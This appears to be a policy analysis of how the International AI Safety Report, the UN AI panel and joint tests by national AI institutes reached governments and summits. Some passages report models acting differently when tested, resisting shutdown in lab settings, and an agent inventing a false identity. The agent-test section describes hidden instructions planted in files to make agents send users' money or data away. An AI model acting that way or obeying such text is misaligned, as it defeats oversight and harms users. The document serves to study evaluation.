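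Both statements are defensible, and the release does include the word "some". But a minister who read only the release would have thought AI agents were several times more capable than the summary indicates. By the standard in the first section, the summary clarified the finding and the release distorted it. Adding four words to the release, "about half the time", would have fixed this. There is no sign of a political motive. Press officers like large numbers, and the larger number also made the report seem more urgent.

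The executive summary and the press release preserve the finding on biological weapons much better. Both say that companies "could not" rule out the "possibility" of meaningful help to novices. The double hedge is awkward but accurate, because the companies' tests had failed to show that the models were safe, which is different from showing that they were dangerous. The summary and the release mostly left out detail. In the chapter, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards. Neither shorter document includes that figure, though a government could use it.

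Loss of control gets less attention as the documents get shorter. The chapter sets out the disagreement among experts and describes the risk as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity. The summary defines the risk and offers reassurance about current systems, but warns that they are improving. None of the release's six highlights, which range from the adoption of AI to deepfakes, covers loss of control. The omission may be reasonable for a summit about the uses of AI, or it may equally reflect caution about a subject that invites ridicule. Someone who read only the release would not have learned about the risk on which experts disagree most. In 2024 the government had included the expert disagreement among the key takeaways it published with the interim report.

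The press release also weakens a related finding. According to the summary, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model is released. The press release describes this consequence as "new challenges around evaluation and safety testing".

The 2026 edition gives politicians space in its opening forewords, alongside one by Bengio. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote of trust, adoption and prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, tied safety to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. The first version of the press release quoted only Narayan. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) then reissued it under the same title with a long quotation from Vaishnaw, the host of the coming summit, taken almost entirely from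 his foreword. This is a fairly harmless way to involve a host government, because readers can see who is speaking and no finding had to change to make room for him.

### The United States withdraws its name

The US Commerce Department had a nominee on the panel in July 2025, but the 2026 edition does not include the United States in its list of countries. When the report was released, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final version. He said the Americans had commented on earlier drafts.

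The United States probably withdrew late. At the end of November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still described a panel from 30 countries, but by February Bengio and colleagues counted 29. A casual reader would not have noticed the change, because the report's usual phrase, "over 30 countries and international organisations", was true of both totals, 33 with the United States and 32 without it.

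The description of the report's backing did change. In October and November the press releases called the report "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". In February it was "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from them. The new wording is better, because the old wording claimed an endorsement, and the 2024 rules give governments no procedure for endorsing the report. It is therefore hard to say exactly what the United States refused, since there was no vote and no declaration to sign. Backing the report seems to have meant agreeing to appear on the list.

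The US government gave no reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for one. American officials may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a general withdrawal from international arrangements. The administration had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. At the New Delhi summit two weeks later, the American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

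The second explanation fits the pattern better, but it does not explain why a government that objects to international reports on principle would spend time commenting on drafts of one. Perhaps officials at the Commerce Department wanted the United States to stay involved and somebody above them did not. The American comments would help settle the question, but they are not public. If the government objected to a particular finding, the rules allowed it to say so in a footnote or an appendix, which would have been more useful to everyone than a missing name.

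Unlike the summary of the Global Environment Outlook, the report did not need American consent, so Bengio could publish it on schedule with the findings intact. But it lost some legitimacy in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and some usefulness in US-China talks, since only China now had a nominee on the panel.

### What leaders took up in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

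Of the three summits, Seoul addressed the report's concerns most closely. On 22 May 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement recognising that models could pose severe risks if they were able to evade human oversight or help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the summit but did not join the statement. Leading AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. They promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

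The interim report probably wasn't the source of the ministers' language, since it came out only five days before their statement and its content differs. In its key takeaways, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* gives disinformation, influence operations, fraud and scams as examples of misuse, and on loss of control it notes only that experts have different views. The ministers' language was firmer and closer to the Bletchley Declaration, which had already singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity. Drafts of the interim report may have reached officials earlier through the panel, but the same governments were already worried about these risks before the report existed.

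In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Its passage on safety commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and singled out only one risk, to the integrity of information. The safety report's first full edition, published 12 days before the summit opened, had devoted much of its length to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement. A spokesman for the British government, which had commissioned the report, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

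The New Delhi declaration went further in the same direction. IAPS found no reference in it to frontier AI or its risks, and described much of its language as aspirational and borrowed from earlier UN resolutions. The companies' new commitments were also milder and included no successor to the Seoul thresholds. The companies promised to share anonymised insights into how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and contexts.

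Yet the 2026 edition contained evidence that suited the New Delhi summit. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Another evaluation, across 83 languages, found much weaker performance in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer economies. These findings bear directly on the companies' promise to test models in more languages. That promise may not have come from the report, since multilingual performance was an obvious subject for a summit in India. The press release included the adoption figures but did not mention language.

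### Influence or neglect

One sign of the report's influence is that it has continued. It was commissioned at Bletchley for a single process, but has had two full editions and two updates, through changes of government and summit theme. China, India and Saudi Arabia all kept nominees on the panel in 2026, and India's minister wrote a foreword to the report, though his own summit's declaration then left out the risks it covered. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and some governments do so. Australia's industry department has a page that presents the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues and names the Australians who contributed. The idea of an evidence dilemma has also spread. In July 2026 the UN panel described the same problem in nearly the same terms, but Bengio was its co-chair, so this is weak evidence that anyone else was persuaded.

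A defender could add that summit declarations are a poor measure of the report's influence, because the host picks the theme long before the report comes out and diplomats usually settle most of the text before leaders arrive. The report may influence policy more slowly, by giving officials in 30 countries the same definitions and starting point when they write rules or plan their own tests. Small governments without an AI safety institute probably gain most from that, because they have no other way to check what companies tell them.

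There is stronger evidence that the report was neglected. As the evidence for several risks grew, leaders wrote less about them. The country with the leading developers withdrew its name from the report. Companies made strong promises in Seoul but weaker ones in New Delhi, and IAPS notes that several Seoul signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had pledged. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but those companies were acting on their Seoul commitments and their own commercial and legal considerations, and no evidence links their decisions to the report.

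The critics are right that there is little sign the report changed any of the three declarations. There is too little evidence to judge whether it had influence elsewhere. A foreword or a government web page shows only that officials had heard of the report, and a nominee on the panel shows only that a government was willing to take part. Better evidence would be a law, a testing programme or a negotiating brief that relied on one of the report's findings, preferably a finding that the government had not already believed.

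The ban on recommendations makes such evidence harder to find, though it probably helped keep governments with very different policies on the same panel. Experts can answer specific questions from governments without making recommendations, as the ozone panels do, but no summit has yet asked Bengio's team such a question. Leaders in Seoul could have asked which tests would show that a model had crossed a company's risk threshold, and put the answer on the agenda in Paris.

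## The UN scientific panel on AI: a first report for the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, published its first report in July 2026. Unlike the safety report, the panel has a formal mandate from the world's governments and must present its findings at a yearly meeting. Governments set its subject and confirmed its members, but they do not help write or approve its reports.

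### The resolution

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

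The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics of each dialogue and write a summary of it. The dialogue has no power to regulate.

While drafting the resolution, negotiators narrowed what the panel could study. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth, dated 17 July, extended it to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The final resolution kept that wording, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and took the military side of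 chemical and biological misuse to be off limits too. Because the experts had no permission to study these subjects, there were no findings on them to delete later.

### Choosing the 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, then recommended a list of 40. Under the resolution, he had to balance regions and sexes, give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and take no more than two people from any country or employer. His list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

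On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate, who had requested the vote, called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

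Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it does not require anyone to publish them, so other delegations have little information for judging a complaint like Ukraine's. The same problem applies to ties to industry. One of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded the cloud-computing company Alibaba Cloud, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes.

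At the same meeting, Britain made a useful request that the new members agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In its first report, the panel said how many meetings it had held but gave no rule for settling disagreements.

### What "preliminary" meant

The members first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. At the launch, Ressa said that the members had written the text in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published the report on Wednesday 1 July, which left delegations two working days to get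 advice from their capitals before the Geneva dialogue opened the following Monday.

The panel had too little time to examine its subjects in depth. Its report covered seven broad subjects in 18 pages, with less than two pages on economics. The panel also left consultation with outside experts until after publication, describing the report as a foundation for that work. The IPCC, by contrast, has outside experts comment on two successive drafts before it finishes a report. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

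Outside reviewers would probably have caught some of the slips. In the chapter on economics, the panel wrote that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, it wrote "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945" and did not mention the United States. The panel also wrote in one passage that most targets of deepfake *pornography* are women, and in another that women and girls are 99% of the targets of deepfake videos in general, a much broader claim. Neither slip affects a major conclusion, but delegates who know they are reading a summary of a summary tend to copy the numbers, and these are wrong or doubtful as written.

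The label also affected how firmly the members stood behind the text. Their disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa instead called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and the "floor of our concern". She reasoned that 40 people from different backgrounds drift towards the centre, so anything alarming in the report had survived a lot of argument. That is a reasonable account of how committees behave, but the report cannot literally be the minimum they all agree on if any member may dissent on any point. The panel also did not mark the disputed points or attach confidence labels like the IPCC's.

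At least one passage reads more like a forecast than a minimal claim. The panel wrote that the field is advancing towards networks of AI agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Bengio was more careful with the journalists. He called self-improvement one plausible scenario, pointed out that some researchers expect progress to level off, and said that nobody knows what AI will be able to do even six months ahead.

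### Findings and gaps

The report is strongest on who builds AI and who can check it. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China 15%. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies decide to share. The panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

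The panel concluded that access to a chatbot does not give a poorer country's government any influence over how the model works or which languages its safeguards cover. To have that influence, the government needs computing power, trained people and the ability to run its own tests. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

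On the risks of the most advanced systems, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that models in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It relied for this part on the International AI Safety Report, which appears twice in its references, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Tanner and colleagues summarised a July discussion whose participants saw international forums converging on the same risks and gave the two reports some of the credit for this convergence.

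The panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the labour market, the environment, and the extent to which AI helps non-state groups with biological weapons. In the labour market, for example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15% in occupations exposed to AI relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

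### "Do not wait"

Guterres introduced the report in New York and left before the questions, saying he did so out of respect for the panel's independence. He drew one lesson from the report, that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He told governments, "Do not wait", and added, "The science is here."

The panel had described the same evidence dilemma as the safety report, and Guterres picked one side of it. He had some support in the text, since the panel wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action". Any listener could also tell that he was a politician urging other politicians to act. The statement "The science is here" is harder to reconcile with the seven gaps.

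Other UN officials went further, and less openly. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the report's account of unequal benefits as "independently verified". The panel had reviewed other people's research but had not verified any of it, and Gill was well placed to know this because he also coordinates the panel's secretariat. UN India's web article *AI explained* stated that, according to the report, the open window for effective global governance "may not stay that way for long". In the relevant passage, the panel had written only that the window remains open. By the standard in the first section, both statements distort the report, because they would lead a reader to think it firmer than the panel did.

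The panel did not always keep to its ban on prescribing policy. When a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, both co-chairs said that recommendations were not their job. Yet in the chapter on democracy, the panel wrote that "the most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people, and to rely less on policing individual posts. This may be right, but it is a recommendation, and Ressa called it the report's strongest directional claim. Elsewhere the panel named a UN-based platform as a promising place for talks between governments and AI developers. UN staff ran the panel's secretariat and UN agencies supplied its rapporteurs, so a sceptical delegation could reasonably ask where that idea came from.

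### In Geneva

More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The panel was scheduled for one hour in plenary, before the ministers, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Governments had largely settled their priorities by then. The organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China had told the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In Geneva the American representative, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Guterres renewed his call for controls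 on autonomous weapons, which the resolution had excluded from both the panel's work and the dialogue.

The clearest use of the report came in the session on safe and trustworthy AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Its Costa Rican co-chair opened with the panel's figures on the number of notable models and shares of computing power. She also credited the panel with a figure it had taken from the UN's trade and development agency, that 118 countries take no real part in the main discussions of AI governance. From these numbers she argued that the countries with the most computing power also decide which risks get measured and in which languages. She proposed that, before the 2027 dialogue, governments agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways to report incidents.

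This is better evidence of influence than a foreword or a web page, because a government used specific findings to support a specific proposal. But even in a session on safety, she based her argument on who owns the computers, not on the panel's findings about deceptive models or loss of control.

The co-chairs' summary of the dialogue seems to have had a similar emphasis. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. The summary calls for moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, which is close to the panel's own wording. Many governments had wanted this before the panel existed, and the report probably gave them better numbers for a case they were already making. Some participants in the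 July discussion gave the report more credit, saying it had helped the UN talk about safety and security as well as capacity. Others found the dialogue abstract.

### Should governments have a say in the text?

While states were negotiating the resolution, researchers disagreed about how close the panel should be to governments. At the launch, Bengio argued for distance, saying that facts and preferences are different kinds of things and that when people mix them "the truth gets distorted". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep the science separate from the policy.

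Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, worried about the opposite danger, that governments could easily ignore a report in which they had no part. They argued that a report governments support gets more publicity and has more effect on policy. They also thought that leaving out the leading AI countries would badly damage the panel's credibility.

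Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which experts without current ties to government or industry would write the report and a council of 40 elected member states would review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote saying it disagreed, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds vote of the council. The council would approve the finished report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. The proposal allows voting, instead of requiring consensus as the IPCC does, because a yearly report leaves no time for long disputes.

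With 40 states, a two-thirds majority is 27. Unlike at the IPCC, a single state could not hold up a sentence. But 14 states could block approval of the whole report, and 27 could rewrite a finding against the experts' advice. IPCC authors can refuse a change that their full report does not support, but the proposal gave the AI experts no such protection. So in one respect the compromise would have given governments more power over the science than the IPCC does. The footnotes are the better part of the proposal, because they leave the finding intact and show readers which government disputes it.

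An early draft of the resolution, from March 2025, proposed two committees, one of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and one of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. The final resolution replaced both with a single panel of 40 experts, who elect their own co-chairs. The co-chairs hear governments' views at meetings with the Assembly up to twice a year, but no state approves, amends or footnotes the report.

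Governments kept other kinds of influence. They decide who sits on the panel and what it may study, and they supply most of its money, since the resolution relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Fudan University's commentary, otherwise favorable to the report, notes that rich countries and foundations are paying for work meant to serve the Global South. The Assembly can also reconsider the terms of both the panel and the dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027. A panel that annoyed enough governments could lose its mandate even if none of them had edited its report.

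After one report, the evidence slightly favours keeping the panel at a distance from governments. The panel published on time, and its report included uncomfortable findings about the two countries that dominate AI. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the report, as it helped to block the summary of the Global Environment Outlook. Letting governments record their objections in footnotes would not have won over the United States, which objected to the UN assessing AI at all. Morse and colleagues' case for footnotes is stronger for governments that support the panel but talk mostly about capacity. Those governments would at least have to read the findings on loss of control if they had to state in a footnote which ones they rejected.

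### The report for New York

The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs must consult with governments so that they can agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. It is also the last dialogue under the current mandate, though the panel's members serve until February 2029.

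Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to take account of earlier dialogue summaries and of contributions from "other stakeholders". That passage does not mention the panel's report, although the panel must present it at the dialogue. A finding left out of the 2026 summary, as loss of control seems to have been, therefore has no guaranteed place in the co-chairs' consultations, and someone will have to raise it.

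The next report will need the outside consultation that the first one lacked, and a clear record of where members disagree. It would also be more relevant if it addressed a question governments have already asked. Costa Rica's proposal contains several, such as which categories of risk countries could share and which tests work across languages. The panel has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states, and it plans a brief on whether existing governance measures work.

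Timing may matter more than any of this. Five days were enough for a diplomat to borrow some figures for a speech, but negotiators usually settle most of a text before the meeting opens. If the panel again publishes in the week before the dialogue, its report will probably come too late to change the text.

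## Joint tests by national AI institutes

The national AI institutes run their own tests, whereas the safety report and the UN panel review tests run by others. Members of the Network have published three joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same model or models. All three appeared as officials gathered in San Francisco in November 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025. Each time, the institutes said they were mainly studying how to test AI and that the scores were secondary.

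The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in the weeks before the Network's first meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scoring rules. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to check whether a model invents an answer. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages.

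The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged in its account of the pilot that the first two benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already score too high for the results to tell them apart. This hardly mattered for a rehearsal, and an easy, well-known test even helps because a strange result is easier to notice.

On GSM8K, Singapore's team first measured the model's score at 89.9%, while the American team measured 96.4% and the British team 94.8%. All three teams had shown the model eight solved problems and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on response length. If a model reaches the limit before it gives a final answer, the computer marks the question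 wrong. The other was output parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the text and can miss a correct answer in a format it does not expect. Fixing both settings raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

GSM8K's standard test has 1,319 questions, so the correction changed the grading of about 83 answers from wrong to right. The American institute gave its own score a margin of 0.5 points either way, which matches one standard error for that number of questions. Singapore's mistake was more than ten times as large as that margin, which accounts for chance in which questions are on the test but not for a program that misreads the answers. The best argument in the pilot for joint testing is that Singapore might never have noticed the mistake alone, since 90% is a believable score.

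On SQuAD 2.0 nobody made a mistake. The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways to see how much it mattered.

| Institute | Solved examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the expected answer) with recall (the share of the expected words that the model gave):

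F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expected answer is "Montreal Protocol" and the model writes "1987 Montreal Protocol treaty", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67. The answer is right, but the two extra words lower its score by a third. Telling the model to answer as briefly as possible would raise the score without improving its reading comprehension.

Which of the three scores is most useful depends on the purpose. Refining the prompts extensively, as the American team did, is better for finding the most a model can do, while basic instructions may be better for measuring ordinary use. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions at the same time, so the pilot cannot show which change helped.

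A delegate who saw only the 89.9% score might conclude that the model fails one school maths problem in ten, when the corrected figure is about one in 26. A delegate who saw both Singaporean scores without the explanation might think Meta had improved the model. The 96.2% score is sound, but it would be a poor basis for ranking Llama against a rival, and it is irrelevant to whether the model is dangerous.

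The same model scored 73.3 and 82.7 on SQuAD, but most readers would see a clear winner if those scores belonged to models from two different countries. A government could make a domestic company's model look better simply by taking more care over its prompts. This risk matters when one country tests another's models, as the American centre has done with Chinese models.

The American institute also found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. There may well be a real gap, but the test may have caused some of the difference, because the institute supplied English examples of reasoning for every language.

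### Ten languages, February 2025

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and translated most of them into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model judged whether each response was acceptable, and fluent speakers of each language then checked its judgements.

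Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in most languages were slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and for at least one model only about half the responses in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable. Privacy was an exception, as English did worse than the best of the other languages by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

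The human checkers disagreed with the automated judge on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Usually the model had given a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge had accepted the response because of the warning. One user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this response but the human checker did not, though a reasonable person could agree with the judge. National law was another complication. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

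These results rest on a single run in each language and on few checkers, so small differences between languages mean little.

Delegates in Paris had none of these percentages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary published on the day the summit opened, contained no scores, and the full report followed in June. The summary was also misleading about where automated judging had failed. It singled out languages with less training data, "such as Telugu and Farsi", but in the full figures disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%) and Farsi (8.9%).

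Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The summary gave the number of attempts but not how many succeeded.

Singapore's version of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary warns readers not to take the tests as a sign that any system is "safe or appropriate for release". In the version hosted by Japan's institute, the phrase is "unsafe or appropriate for release". Singapore's version also lists chemical and biological capabilities among the subjects that need robust evaluations, while the other mentions only cybersecurity. The Network has not explained the differences. Without knowing which version came first, an outsider cannot tell whether chemical and biological capabilities were added or removed.

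### Agents, July 2025

The largest joint test covered AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the Network published the results to accompany its meeting in Vancouver.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind was careless, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

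Across the languages, the stronger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%. The institutes counted harmful actions as failures, but also refusals of innocent tasks and, on careless requests, an inability to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in execution failures. With 156 tasks, a single-language score near either average has a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus seven or eight points, so most rankings of languages would be unreliable.

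Automated judging was worse than in the earlier test. The two judge models disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising people to use such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office deliberately varied the test settings. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output made one model perform worse but barely affected the other. The pilot's lesson about small changes therefore does not hold for every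 setting. However, the institutes warned that a tight token limit could hide what more capable models can do. They also found faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, which may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

### Who ran the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published reports and recorded what each member did.

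| Member | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests |
| United States | Led and ran tests | Commented on cyber analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Co-led, ran tests in Japanese | Translated, checked results |
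| Australia | Not named | Ran tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests |
| France | Not named | Supplied a cyber benchmark, checked results | Supplied tasks, ran variations |
| South Korea | Not named | Translated, checked results | Ran variations |
| European Union | Not named | Commented on analysis | Ran cyber tests |
| Canada | Not named | Translated, checked results | Translated, checked results |
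| Kenya | Not named | Checked Swahili results | Wrote ten fraud tasks, checked Swahili results |

Kenya's role grew, but Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test in this way does not enable a country to evaluate AI independently. They note that the automated judges in the agent test were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and that the people best placed to notice this had the least control over the scoring. They propose that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

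The evidence doesn't show that anybody kept Kenya out. Canada, a much richer country, had a similar role, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have chosen that role. Running everything on one platform is also quicker and avoids accidental differences in settings. But it removes the check that worked best in the pilot, where three teams ran the same test separately and a mistake showed up as a disagreement between their results. Human checkers can catch some errors by reading the responses, but they are less likely to notice that a response limit was too low for every language.

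### The new name

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress", and the announcement linked trust to adoption, new jobs and business growth.

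The new name fits the joint work, which members had described as a study of method since the pilot. It also fits American policy. The United States had already taken "safety" out of its own institute's name and had not taken part in the agent test, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and remains a member. Two months after that meeting, it declined to back Bengio's safety report. The Network may have had to drop the word to keep the United States, which has most of the leading developers, as a member, although no government has said so.

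Members have since put the new name on older work. Since an update in June 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page on the language test, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), has attributed the exercise to the renamed Network. The page still credits "AI Safety Institutes" from several countries but does not give the Network's former name.

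### Agreed practices and open questions

On 13 February 2026, three days before the New Delhi summit was due to open, the Network published eight points of agreement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, choose settings that suit that purpose and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check the quality of their results, include estimates of uncertainty and report each evaluation separately. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists. Tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

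The points on this list are all sensible, and many follow from the joint tests, but few governments, if any, would object to them. The list could help a delegate in New Delhi judge evidence, but it contains no evidence about AI. The contentious matters were among the five open questions, which included what to make public, what to test first when money is short, and whether to start from a theory of how a model could cause harm.

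The American account of the same list had a different tone. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests. None of the eight points concerns authoritarian governments, so the politics affected only the presentation. That presentation still gives countries outside the Network a reason to distrust a list they might otherwise have used.

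Five months later, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on a draft from NIST and is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Several of its rules would have helped in the pilot. Evaluators should start with a small trial run, compare the results with scores that the developer or others have published, and investigate any large discrepancy. They should read the model's responses as well as the totals. If they adjust prompts to raise a score, they should take the final score from a different set of questions, because the prompts may suit only the questions they were tuned on.

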